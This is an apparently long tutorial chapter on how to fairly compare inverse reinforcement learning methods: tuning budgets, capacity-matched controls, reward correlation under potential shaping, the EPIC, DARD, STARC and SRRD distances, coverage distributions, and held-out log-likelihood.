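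Researchers can also cross factors other than method and features. To find out why a neural-network method beats a linear one, for example, they can cross the reward's form (linear or network) with the training procedure (old or new). Each additional factor with two settings doubles the number of runs, so crossing all seven differences listed above would take 128 runs. Most studies have to hold several of these factors fixed, and their results then apply only to the fixed values.

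### Capacity-matched controls

New components often add parameters. For example, a neural-network reward could be given a module that infers a driver's mood from earlier trips. The network might then predict better simply because it is larger, even if the inferred mood were useless.

A capacity-matched control is a baseline with the same features, architecture and training budget as the new method, lacking only the component under test. In this example, the control could keep the extra module but feed it earlier trips by another driver chosen at random. If the control predicted as well as the full method, the improvement would not come from the driver's own history. The Arctic shipping study includes such a control.

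Such a control is necessary whenever the new component adds parameters, layers or training steps. If the new method is smaller than the baseline and still outperforms it, extra capacity can't be the reason, but the baseline may have been too large for the data. In that case, the right control is a smaller or more strongly regularised baseline.

### Comparing reward forms in Objectworld

*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) varies the form of the reward while keeping the features the same. Its main test is Objectworld, a grid that Levine and colleagues introduced for nonlinear IRL. In the largest version, 50 objects lie at random on a 32 × 32 grid, and each object has an inner and an outer colour. A cell's features are its distances to the nearest object of each outer colour and of each inner colour.

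The true reward depends on only two of these distances. It is 1 if a cell is within three cells of the first outer colour and within two cells of the second, −1 if only the first condition holds, and 0 otherwise.

The models all use the maximum-entropy framework but turn the features φ into a reward in different ways. The parameter counts are from a second experiment, on museum visitors, which has 15 features.

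| Reward form | Reward of a state | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | θ · φ | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | −½ (straight-line distance from φ to θ)² | 15 |
| Hyperbolic distance | −½ (distance from φ to θ in a curved space)² | 15 |
| Neural network | output of the network for input φ | 1,601 |

The score is the expected value difference, which is how much less true return the best policy for the learned reward earns than the truly optimal policy. Rusu and colleagues repeated each condition 16 times and also tested the learned rewards on four new grids with the objects in different places. The hyperbolic models did best, both as the number of demonstrations grew and as the grid became more crowded.

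Comparing the linear, Euclidean and hyperbolic models is informative because they have the same inputs and number of parameters. A plausible reason for the result is that only the hyperbolic reward can combine features to express a rule such as "the second colour is good, but only near the first". The linear and Euclidean rewards add up a separate contribution from each feature.

The reward classes have equal parameter counts but still differ in flexibility. A linear reward can exclude an irrelevant colour with a weight of zero. In the Euclidean form, feature i contributes −½(φᵢ − θᵢ)², which no value of θᵢ makes constant, so even irrelevant colours affect the reward. The hyperbolic form has the same limitation.

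The hyperbolic models also use a different optimiser, which takes steps of limited length along a curved surface and uses an approximate gradient that omits one factor of the exact formula. Running the hyperbolic code with curvature near zero is an easy way to check whether this matters. Hyperbolic distance approaches ordinary distance as the curvature approaches zero, so the code should reproduce the Euclidean model's score. If it didn't, the optimiser would account for some of the reported gap.

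The neural network's weaker result is the hardest to interpret. A network can also combine features, so its reward class is unlikely to be the problem. It may have had too little data, an unsuitable architecture or poor settings. Rusu and colleagues do not report a tuning budget for any model, and they treat curvature as an adjustable setting, which gave the hyperbolic form two entries in the Objectworld comparison. They also omit a natural nonlinear baseline, the Gaussian-process method that Levine and colleagues proposed alongside Objectworld.

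The museum experiment uses the recorded paths of 26 visitors to a ceramics gallery, with 18 for training, four for validation and four for testing. The more strongly curved hyperbolic model produced the most realistic simulated paths. It has 15 parameters and the network has 1,601, so the network may have overfitted the 18 training paths. A network with a single hidden unit would need only 18 parameters and could still combine features. If this smaller network matched the hyperbolic model, the hyperbolic model's small size would explain its result better than its curved geometry. Four test paths are also too few to establish a small difference.

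### How implementation and tuning can reverse a ranking

The largest experiments on implementation choices come from imitation learning, where the aim is to copy the demonstrator's behaviour. The adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL train a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given action came from the demonstrator. A formula converts D into a reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise it.

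Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, built one program with more than 50 adjustable settings and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. They chose the settings at random for each agent and judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect from trying 13 random configurations.

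One of the choices was the reward formula. GAIL's formula, −ln(1 − D), is always positive. This gave it a large advantage on tasks where a mistake ends the episode, as with Hopper, the one-legged robot in the first section, but the advantage disappeared once the program handled the ends of episodes properly. AIRL's formula did best with demonstrations from trained agents, while GAIL's did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations. Rescaling the inputs often had a larger effect than either the reward formula or the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

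The study also shows that changing one component at a time can mislead. Earlier researchers, using a single configuration, had concluded that the gradient penalty, a regulariser, was necessary for good performance. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on four of the same simulated robots with no explicit regulariser. Unregularised discriminators worked much better with a very low learning rate, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Removing the regulariser but keeping the old learning rate therefore makes the regulariser look more important than it is. After swapping a component, researchers should retune the settings likely to interact with it.

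Arulkumaran and Lillrank put six algorithms into one codebase and gave each the same budget of 30 tuning trials. GAIL performed best overall, but they could not get three of the others to work, including GMMIL, which compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstrator's directly instead of training a discriminator. On a four-legged robot with 25 demonstrations, GAIL scored 5,558 and GMMIL scored −8.

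The same three methods had worked in an early version of the codebase, where the policy learned only from fresh experience. For the final comparison, Arulkumaran and Lillrank switched them to a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses old experience, and they suspect this change caused the failures. An equal tuning budget cannot make up for a shared component that does not suit a method.

Tuning alone can also reverse a ranking. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, trained more than 10,000 agents and tested how well settings chosen on one task worked on another. The scores below are for Humanoid, a simulated human body, and are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

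| | Settings chosen on Humanoid | Settings chosen on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The adversarial method wins easily when its settings are chosen for the task, but with settings borrowed from another task it barely beats a random policy and loses to behavioural cloning. A researcher who carefully tuned a new method and ran the baseline with another task's default settings could produce either result, depending on which method was new.

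*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares algorithms that learn policies from fixed datasets and also concludes that tuning can substantially change their ranking. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and argues that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its settings than on its mathematical properties. In one of those experiments, a well-known algorithm improved significantly when researchers replaced only its optimiser.

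All of this evidence is about policy quality, not the accuracy of learned rewards. It probably applies to IRL too, since many IRL methods train a policy while learning the reward, but the effect on reward correlation could be much larger or smaller.

### Choosing settings without using the true reward

In a simulation, researchers can tune a method by picking the settings with the highest reward correlation. This leaks information about the true reward into the method, and a real user would not have that information.

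The two commuter runs in the first section, which differ only in their starting weights, show how much this can matter. Someone who tuned the starting weights on reward correlation would pick the run with the higher score and report near-perfect recovery. The demonstrations give no reason to prefer that run, so a real user could pick it only by luck.

Tuning on true return is common and has the same problem. Arulkumaran and Lillrank chose their settings this way. Hussenot and colleagues object that anyone who had the true reward could train a policy on it directly. When they chose settings without the true reward, all three of their algorithms did much worse on tasks with a simulated robot hand. This suggests that published scores can greatly overstate the performance a user would get.

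Held-out likelihood is a more realistic criterion because it needs only demonstrations, but it favours methods that maximise likelihood in training. Hussenot and colleagues found a similar bias when they chose between algorithms by the error in predicted actions. The chosen algorithms performed about as well as behavioural cloning, even where another algorithm was better, probably because behavioural cloning minimises that error. Likelihood also can't distinguish between the two commuter runs, and it can't be computed for methods that assign no probabilities to actions.

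Researchers can also tune on separate tasks. They use the true reward in one set of simulations, freeze the settings, and evaluate the methods on new tasks. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) does this, reserving 100 tasks and 32 random seeds for tuning. However, the settings may not transfer, as the Humanoid results show.

No tuning rule is neutral, so researchers should declare one before looking at any test results and apply it to every method. For most comparisons, a sensible default is the likelihood of demonstrations in a validation set that is separate from the final test set. If a method has no likelihood, tuning all the methods on separate tasks is better than giving that method its own rule. Scores from methods tuned on the true reward can still be useful as an upper limit, if they are clearly labeled as such.

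Every method should also get an equal search budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends giving each algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, and reporting its search space, the number of trials and the metric used to select the final settings. The settings themselves can differ, since a learning rate that suits one method may work badly for another.

When one method gets a longer search over settings than another, noise alone can make it look better. Suppose all settings are equally good and validation scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. The best of five scores will be about 0.023 nats above the average, and the best of 100 will be about 0.050 above it. The method with the longer search appears to lead by 0.027 nats, more than half of what the new algorithm contributed in the two-by-two example. Fresh test data removes this false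 lead, but not the real advantage of a longer search when some settings are better than others.

Even an equal number of trials can be unfair. In the comparison by Arulkumaran and Lillrank, the number of settings to tune within the 30 trials ranged from seven to 18, depending on the algorithm. One way to deal with this is to report results for several budgets. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) estimates the performance to expect from the best of a fixed number of random trials. If n trials have scores s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, the expected best of k random draws from them, with repeats allowed, is

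Σᵢ sᵢ [(i/n)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/n)ᵏ]

For example, suppose four random settings give a new method log-likelihoods of −1.60, −1.60, −1.60 and −1.30, while the baseline scores −1.45 with every setting. With one trial, the new method's expected score is about −1.53, which is worse than the baseline. With three trials, its expected best score is about −1.43, which is better. Reporting only the −1.30 would hide how much searching it took.

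The same number of training steps may be plenty for one method and too few for another. A linear maximum-entropy model should train until its gradient is close to zero. Networks usually need to stop earlier to avoid overfitting, so they should share a stopping rule based on validation data. If the methods learn at very different speeds, it helps to report their scores at several points in training.

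The declared rule should cover the summary statistic too. The *Benchmark Summary* for imitation, a Python library, reports ten runs per task, with every method run from that library. AIRL trails behavioural cloning by 0.14 on the mean normalised score, but by only 0.02 on the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. AIRL did very badly in some runs, and these lower the mean more than the interquartile mean.

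None of these precautions helps if the baseline has a bug. Shared code reduces the risk, and so does running each implementation on a problem with a known answer, such as the three-option example.

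## Measuring agreement with a known true reward

When researchers simulate the demonstrator, they write the true reward themselves, so they can compare it directly with the reward that an IRL method returns. They usually summarise this comparison with reward correlation, which requires no further policy training and can reveal errors in states the demonstrator never visited. But the correlation depends on two choices that papers often leave unstated: how to treat different rewards that produce the same behaviour, and which states or transitions to compare.

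### What correlation ignores

Suppose researchers evaluate both rewards at the same n states or transitions and get true values x₁, …, xₙ and learned values y₁, …, yₙ. The Pearson correlation is

ρ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It equals 1 when the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, and −1 when the multiplier is negative.

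Correlation ignores a reward's offset and positive scale. This is usually sensible, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number often doesn't change the best behaviour. But as the first section explained, an offset can change the best behaviour when episodes vary in length, and the scale affects how a soft-optimal agent behaves.

Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank, gives tied values their average rank, and then applies the same formula. It therefore ignores any change that keeps the values in order, even though the distances between values also matter because agents add rewards up. Suppose three states have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and a method learns 0, 2 and 3. The Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.93. Now suppose an agent can either visit the middle state twice or visit each of the other two once. Visiting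 the middle state twice earns less under the true reward (2 against 3) but more under the learned reward (4 against 3), so the learned reward leads the agent to choose the worse plan.

Neither correlation is defined if one of the rewards is constant over the sample, which happens easily with sparse rewards. If the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, a sample that misses the goal can't be used to score any method.

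For linear rewards, researchers can also compare the learned and true weight vectors, for example by the cosine of the angle between them. This makes sense only if the methods use the same features and scaling. In the three-option example, the true weights are (1, −1). If one method records the second feature in units ten times larger, the identical reward has weights (1, −10), and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.77. Duplicate features distort the cosine even more, since weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two copies of the same feature give the same reward but have a cosine of 0. Comparing reward values avoids both problems and works for neural networks, whose weights have no counterpart in the true reward.

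### Equivalent rewards that look opposed

Potential shaping causes a more serious problem because it can make a perfect answer look bad. Suppose an agent in state s0 can stay there or move to s1. From s1 it can go back to s0 or reach the goal, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential Φ is 5 for s1 and 0 for both s0 and the goal. Shaping adds 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward.

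| Transition | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| s1 to goal | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| s1 to s0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| s0 to s0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over these four transitions, the Pearson correlation between the true and shaped rewards is −0.44 and the Spearman correlation is −0.26, yet the two rewards have the same optimal policy. From s1, going straight to the goal has a true return of 1, and going back to s0 first has a true return of 0.81. Under the shaped reward, these returns are −4 and −4.19. Shaping lowers both by 5, the potential of s1, so the difference between them is still 0.19.

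The soft-optimal policies are the same for a similar reason. Shaping lowers every soft action value in a state by that state's potential, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged. A method that returned the shaped reward would therefore fit the demonstrations exactly as well as the true reward does, but it would score lower than a random guess on plain correlation.

A shared set of state-only features can remove much of this ambiguity, because the shaping term depends on where the agent goes next and a state-only reward cannot. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) states that rewards can be equivalent in this way only if they depend on the whole transition.

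Two state-only rewards can differ by shaping if, in every state, all actions lead to the same expected potential. In the example, s0 leads to s0 or s1, so s0 and s1 must have equal potentials, and s1 leads to s0 or the goal, so s0 and the goal must also have equal potentials. Since all three potentials are equal, shaping can add at most a constant, which does not affect correlation.

The commuter is an exception because a driver already on a road has only one way to go, so the potential can change along the route without affecting any choice. The weights (1.39, 0) and (0, −0.69) therefore fit the same mornings equally well. Researchers can check a small environment for this ambiguity by solving the linear equations that the potentials must satisfy before running any experiments. Any solution that is not constant means state-only features have not removed the ambiguity. With a shared linear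 reward, the shaping term must also be a weighted sum of the features, which rules out more cases.

### EPIC, step by step

Researchers need to remove the shaping from rewards that depend on actions or next states before correlating them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first widely used way to do this, a three-step method called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

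1. Canonicalise both rewards, which means converting each to a standard form that shaping cannot change:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γm(s′) − γm̄

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving s with a random action and a random next state, each drawn from a chosen distribution, and m̄ is the average of m over states drawn from the next-state distribution. The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, which is the distribution of states or transitions used for the comparison. The distance between the rewards is then D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

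The first step works because shaping affects a transition's reward and the related average rewards in the same way. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels the part of the shaping that depends on the potential of s′, and the last term removes a constant.

In the four-transition example, suppose all three states are equally likely in the averages and the true reward is 0 for every other pair of states. The true and shaped rewards then have the same canonical values, 0.20, 0.57, −0.43 and −0.10 in the order of the table. Their correlation rises from −0.44 to 1, and the EPIC distance is 0.

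The EPIC distance ranges from 0 to 1 but is not linear in the correlation. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, so a distance of 0.6 is poor even though it is near the middle of the range. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the true return lost by optimising the learned reward, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions made by the optimal policies for the true and learned rewards.

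Correlating the total returns of whole episodes seems simpler, but shaping can still affect the result, because the shaping terms cancel along a trajectory except for the potentials of the first and last states. In a task with a point moving along a line from random starting positions, Gleave and colleagues measured a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards using return correlation, and less than 0.001 using EPIC.

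### What later distances changed

EPIC's averages include every pair of states, even those the agent cannot move between. In the small example, five of the nine pairs are impossible transitions. Suppose a learned reward matches the true reward on all four possible transitions but assigns 3 to the impossible jump from s0 to the goal. The two rewards produce identical behaviour, but the correlation between their canonical forms is −0.03 and the EPIC distance is 0.72, about the distance expected for an unrelated reward.

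A neural network can easily produce such values, because nothing in its training data constrains its output on jumps that never happen. Wulfe and colleagues therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to draw the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − k(s) + γk(s′) − γE[R(S′, A, S″)]

Here k(s) is the average reward for leaving s with a random action A, counting only next states that can follow. In the last term, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′.

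In their experiment with a simulated robot arm, a policy trained with a reward network learned from reward labels had a return of 82.3, about the same as the 82.4 from training with the true reward. A policy trained with a network learned from preferences between trajectories had a return of only 32.8. On transitions from a random policy, EPIC nevertheless gave the better network the larger distance from the true reward, 0.182 against 0.165. DARD ranked the two networks correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, but that small gap barely reflects how differently the policies performed.

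Wulfe and colleagues found DARD unsuitable when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robotics tasks with short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. DARD also still uses some impossible transitions. In the small example, canonicalising the move from s0 to s1 can pair S′ = s0 with S″ = goal, the same jump that made EPIC's result misleading.

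Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, made a more thorough change. Their standardised reward comparison (STARC) metrics also remove the freedom to move reward between an action's possible next states, which does not affect behaviour but which neither EPIC nor DARD cancels. Each metric canonicalises the two rewards, divides each by its overall size, and measures the distance between the results. Their main canonical form, value-adjusted levelling (VAL), is

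C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. This is the action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it is than the fixed policy's average from the same state. In the four-transition example with a random policy, the true and shaped rewards both become 0.06, 0.21, −0.21 and −0.06. The formula never uses an impossible transition, so the spurious reward of 3 has no effect.

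Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret. EPIC has no lower limit, since two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have a positive EPIC distance. Skalse and colleagues also compared distance with regret over 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL with the same kind of norm. Changing how VAL measures size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873, while an unsuitable choice cut the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

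VAL is harder to use in large environments, where researchers must estimate V from samples. When Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm, they measured a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct distance is 0. The distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, wrong target and 1.38 for a random reward. These distances rank the three rewards correctly but are not reliable as absolute measures of quality.

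The sparsity-resilient reward distance (SRRD) is meant for cases where researchers have only a log of transitions and their rewards, which leaves gaps in the averages that EPIC needs. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) applied 1,000 random shapings to a constant reward in an environment with eight states. EPIC should map all the shaped rewards to the same value. It did when every transition was available, but the results had a standard deviation of 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

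SRRD adds four more averages to the formula, chosen so that the leftover shaping mostly cancels even when the log is incomplete. Relative to the reward, the leftover shaping is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest reward. These limits assume the log contains nearly all the transitions that the environment's rules allow.

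Nyanhongo and colleagues also used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. Its lead was largest on hand-written rewards. In a gridworld where the researchers had added shaping to those rewards, SRRD matched 75.8% of them to the right agent, compared with 69.3% for EPIC. On rewards that AIRL learned in the same gridworld, the figures were 86.2% and 84.9%, and Pearson distance without canonicalisation reached 82.3%.

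In most IRL benchmarks, researchers can evaluate both the true and the learned reward on any transition, so the problem SRRD addresses doesn't arise. But the learned reward may be meaningless far from the training data, which is a reason to prefer VAL where the environment is small enough to compute V exactly. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that VAL requires much of the computation that direct comparison is supposed to avoid, because it has to compute value functions. This is a reasonable objection for large environments, but in a small one, computing V for a fixed policy only requires solving a single set of linear equations.

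None of the newer distances has replaced EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses it to score vision-language models as reward functions, on the grounds that it captures "only the differences that affect optimal behavior". The results of Wulfe, Skalse and their colleagues show that this claim is too strong.

### The coverage distribution can decide the result

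Even with shaping removed, a correlation describes only the states or transitions in the sample. Over all five states, the two commuter runs from the first section have reward correlations of about 0.52 and above 0.99. Without home and the office, both runs have a correlation of exactly 1 over the three remaining road states, because each gives the motorway a higher reward than the streets, as the true reward does.

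Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how badly this can go wrong. In a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal, Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward for Mirage and four learned rewards, computed on transitions from three sources. The last column gives the true return of a policy trained on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward gets −5.19.

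| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture of both | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state–action reward | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The four learned rewards keep the same order in every column, so the choice of distribution does not affect their ranking. But Mirage comes first under the random and expert policies, even though it leads to one of the worst returns. Neither policy reaches the false goal often, but the mixture does, because the expert steers the point around the wall and the random actions then carry it off course. Under the mixture, Mirage's correlation with the true reward drops from above 0.999 to 0.68.

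Expert transitions are convenient because researchers already have them, but they may cover too few situations for a reliable comparison. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used 1,024 transitions from a competent policy to compare automatically designed rewards with reference rewards. EPIC distance had almost no relation to benchmark score, with a Spearman correlation of −0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on a set of simulated robots. A useful distance would give a strongly negative correlation. Narrow coverage may be part of the reason, since a competent policy rarely visits the states that a bad reward would lead an agent into. EPIC's use of impossible transitions could also have contributed.

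Methods in the same comparison can also be scored on different distributions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) scores methods by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories, from −1 to 1. Its new method scores 0.72 on a walking task, where the best alternative scores 0.65, and 0.60 on a running task, where the best alternative scores 0.88. The trajectories came from training. If each method was scored on trajectories from its own run, part of any gap could come from the trajectories rather than the rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the same coefficient and calls it a strong measure when the trajectories are numerous and diverse.

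### Separating visited from unvisited states

A broad sample mixes states that the demonstrator visited with states that the data contain little information about, and a single correlation over both can be misleadingly high or low. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right on 90% of states and exactly reversed on the 10% that the demonstrator never visited. If both groups have the same mean and spread of rewards, the overall correlation is 0.8, which is high enough to hide the reversal.

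A method can also get a fairly high correlation by learning only which states were visited. Suppose two visited states have true rewards of 2 and 1, and two unvisited states have true rewards of 1 and 0. A method that gives 1 to every visited state and 0 to every other state has a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward, although it cannot tell the better state from the worse one in either group.

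Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study several agents that share an environment but have different rewards. They report results separately for each agent's on-support states, which that agent visited, and its off-support states, which only other agents visited. Their method, LowRank, assumes that the agents' choice patterns are combinations of a few shared patterns, so data from one agent can help fill gaps in another's.

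They also handle shaping by normalising the true rewards to average zero over the actions in each state. For any reward on state–action pairs, exactly one reward with this property has the same soft-optimal policy, and VAL produces it when its fixed policy is uniformly random.

The next table gives off-support Pearson correlations for eight agents, at 500 and 100 observed decisions per agent. GenPQR and IQ-Learn learn from each agent separately, and the multi-intent method sorts the agents into four clusters.

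| Method | Highway driving | Four-room grid | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowRank | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.78 / 0.74 |
| GenPQR | 0.79 / −0.11 | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.14 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.68 / −0.11 | 0.13 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| Multi-intent | 0.85 / 0.30 | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.34 |

With 100 decisions on the highway task, the two single-agent methods get the direction of the reward slightly wrong in unvisited states, while LowRank stays close to the true reward. With 10,000 decisions, the single-agent methods nearly match LowRank on that task because each agent has seen most of the road conditions itself, but gaps remain in the other two environments.

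These results are good evidence that pooling data helps, but they don't show that LowRank draws better inferences from the same data. In an off-support state, LowRank can learn from other agents' choices, while the single-agent methods have no data. The multi-intent method is a fairer comparison because it also pools data, and LowRank clearly beats it in two of the three environments at 500 decisions. Every true reward in the study is a weighted sum of the same four features, which probably suits a method that looks for shared structure. The off-support results cover only states that some agent visited, so they don't measure performance in states that no agent reached.

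Small differences in definition may also matter here. LowRank's off-support correlation is 0.74 in one table of the study and 0.40 in another, both for eight simulated users of the recommender system with 100 decisions each. The simulated users may have different reward weights in the two experiments. The values may also be pooled differently, since only the first table calls its correlation "global". Anyone quoting such a figure should say which users it covers and whether it is an average of separate correlations or a single correlation over all the values.

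### A current example

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both Pearson and Spearman correlations for nine methods on six tasks, making it one of the fuller recent comparisons. The paper's own method, LFIRL, learns the reward in a fixed sequence of steps instead of alternating between updating the reward and updating a policy. The table shows the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation for three of the tasks and the average over all six.

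| Method | Medium maze | Kitchen robot | Push-T (pushing a block) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.85 |
| ML-IRL | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.72 |
| DIFO | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.76 |
| AIRL | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.74 |
| ValueDICE | 0.61 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
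| DRAIL | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| CLARE | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.51 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.66 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.64 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.45 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.54 |

LFIRL has the highest Pearson correlation on five of the six tasks and also the highest Spearman correlation on five. Some rankings depend on the measure. On Push-T, DIFO leads on Pearson and LFIRL on Spearman, while CLARE ties for sixth on Pearson and for second on Spearman. CLARE's reward evidently puts the samples in nearly the right order but gets the distances between them wrong.

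Chen and colleagues say that they score every method on the same state–action samples, which rules out one confound. In describing the comparison, they do not say which policy produced the samples or whether the demonstrator had visited them. The table shows agreement near good behaviour if the samples came from the expert, or across a broader range of behaviour if they came from a mixture of policies. The Mirage result shows how much measured agreement can depend on the choice of samples.

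Their account also mentions no canonicalisation, which matters especially for LFIRL because the demonstrations determine its action values only up to an offset b(s) in each state. LFIRL chooses b with a separate rule that favours small rewards and sets the value of final states to zero. Changing b adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward of each transition, which is potential shaping with Φ = −b. A raw correlation therefore depends partly on how close the potential from that rule is to the benchmark's.

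The offset still has value, because removing it also lowered performance on the researchers' other tests, and a well-chosen potential can make a reward easier to learn from. But LFIRL's 0.08 lead in average Pearson correlation could come partly from its choice of potential rather than from better inference about what the demonstrator wanted. Canonicalising all nine rewards and recomputing the table would settle the question without retraining.

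### A procedure for measuring reward correlation

1. **Choose the coverage distribution before scoring any method.** In a small environment, researchers can use every reachable transition. In a larger one, a mixture of expert and random behaviour is a sensible default. If the reward is meant for use in a changed environment, the sample should include transitions from that environment. The write-up should state the source, the number of transitions and their weights.

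2. **Use the same samples for every method.** Researchers should draw the transitions once, save them, and evaluate the true reward and all the learned rewards on that file. Trajectories from a method's own trained policy should not enter its score unless they enter everyone else's too.

3. **Canonicalise wherever the reward class allows shaping.** This applies to nearly all rewards that depend on actions or next states, and to state-only rewards in environments with forced moves like the commuter's. VAL with one fixed policy for all methods is the best choice when V is easy to compute. Otherwise, researchers can use DARD if they have a good simulator, or EPIC with a check on how the learned rewards behave on impossible transitions. They should publish the raw correlation next to the canonical one, because a large gap between them shows that the methods differ mainly in shaping.

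4. **Report visited and unvisited states separately.** Researchers should canonicalise over the full sample first and split it afterwards, so that both groups use the same version of each reward. Each group needs its own Pearson and Spearman correlations and its own sample size. If the true reward is constant within a group, the correlation does not exist there, and the table should say so instead of showing a zero.

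## Measuring how well a learned reward predicts demonstrations

Reward correlation requires a known true reward, so researchers can use it only in simulations. When the demonstrators are real people or ships, researchers usually use held-out log-likelihood instead.

### Reading a log-likelihood

Suppose the test set contains N decisions, and in decision i the demonstrator took action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The held-out log-likelihood per decision is

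ℓ = (1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A perfect score is zero, and worse scores are more negative. Some papers drop the minus sign and call the result the negative log-likelihood, so that lower is better.

If two models differ by d nats per decision, the better one gives the demonstrated actions e^d times as much probability, as a geometric average. In the Arctic shipping study, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues report −1.757 nats for the linear reward and −1.492 for AIRL with a neural-network reward. The difference is 0.265 nats, and e^0.265 is 1.30, so they describe AIRL as 30% better. The 30% refers to the average probability of the demonstrated actions, not to the number of decisions predicted correctly.

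The log-likelihood per trajectory sums the log-probabilities of the decisions in each trajectory instead of averaging them, so the same gap looks much larger. The Arctic test voyages have about 85 decisions each, so 0.265 nats per decision becomes about 23 nats per voyage, or a probability ratio of several billion. This measure is the natural one for models that assign probabilities to whole paths. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes it as the average return of the demonstrations minus log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated returns of all possible trajectories. Leaving trajectories out of Z raises the score without improving the reward.

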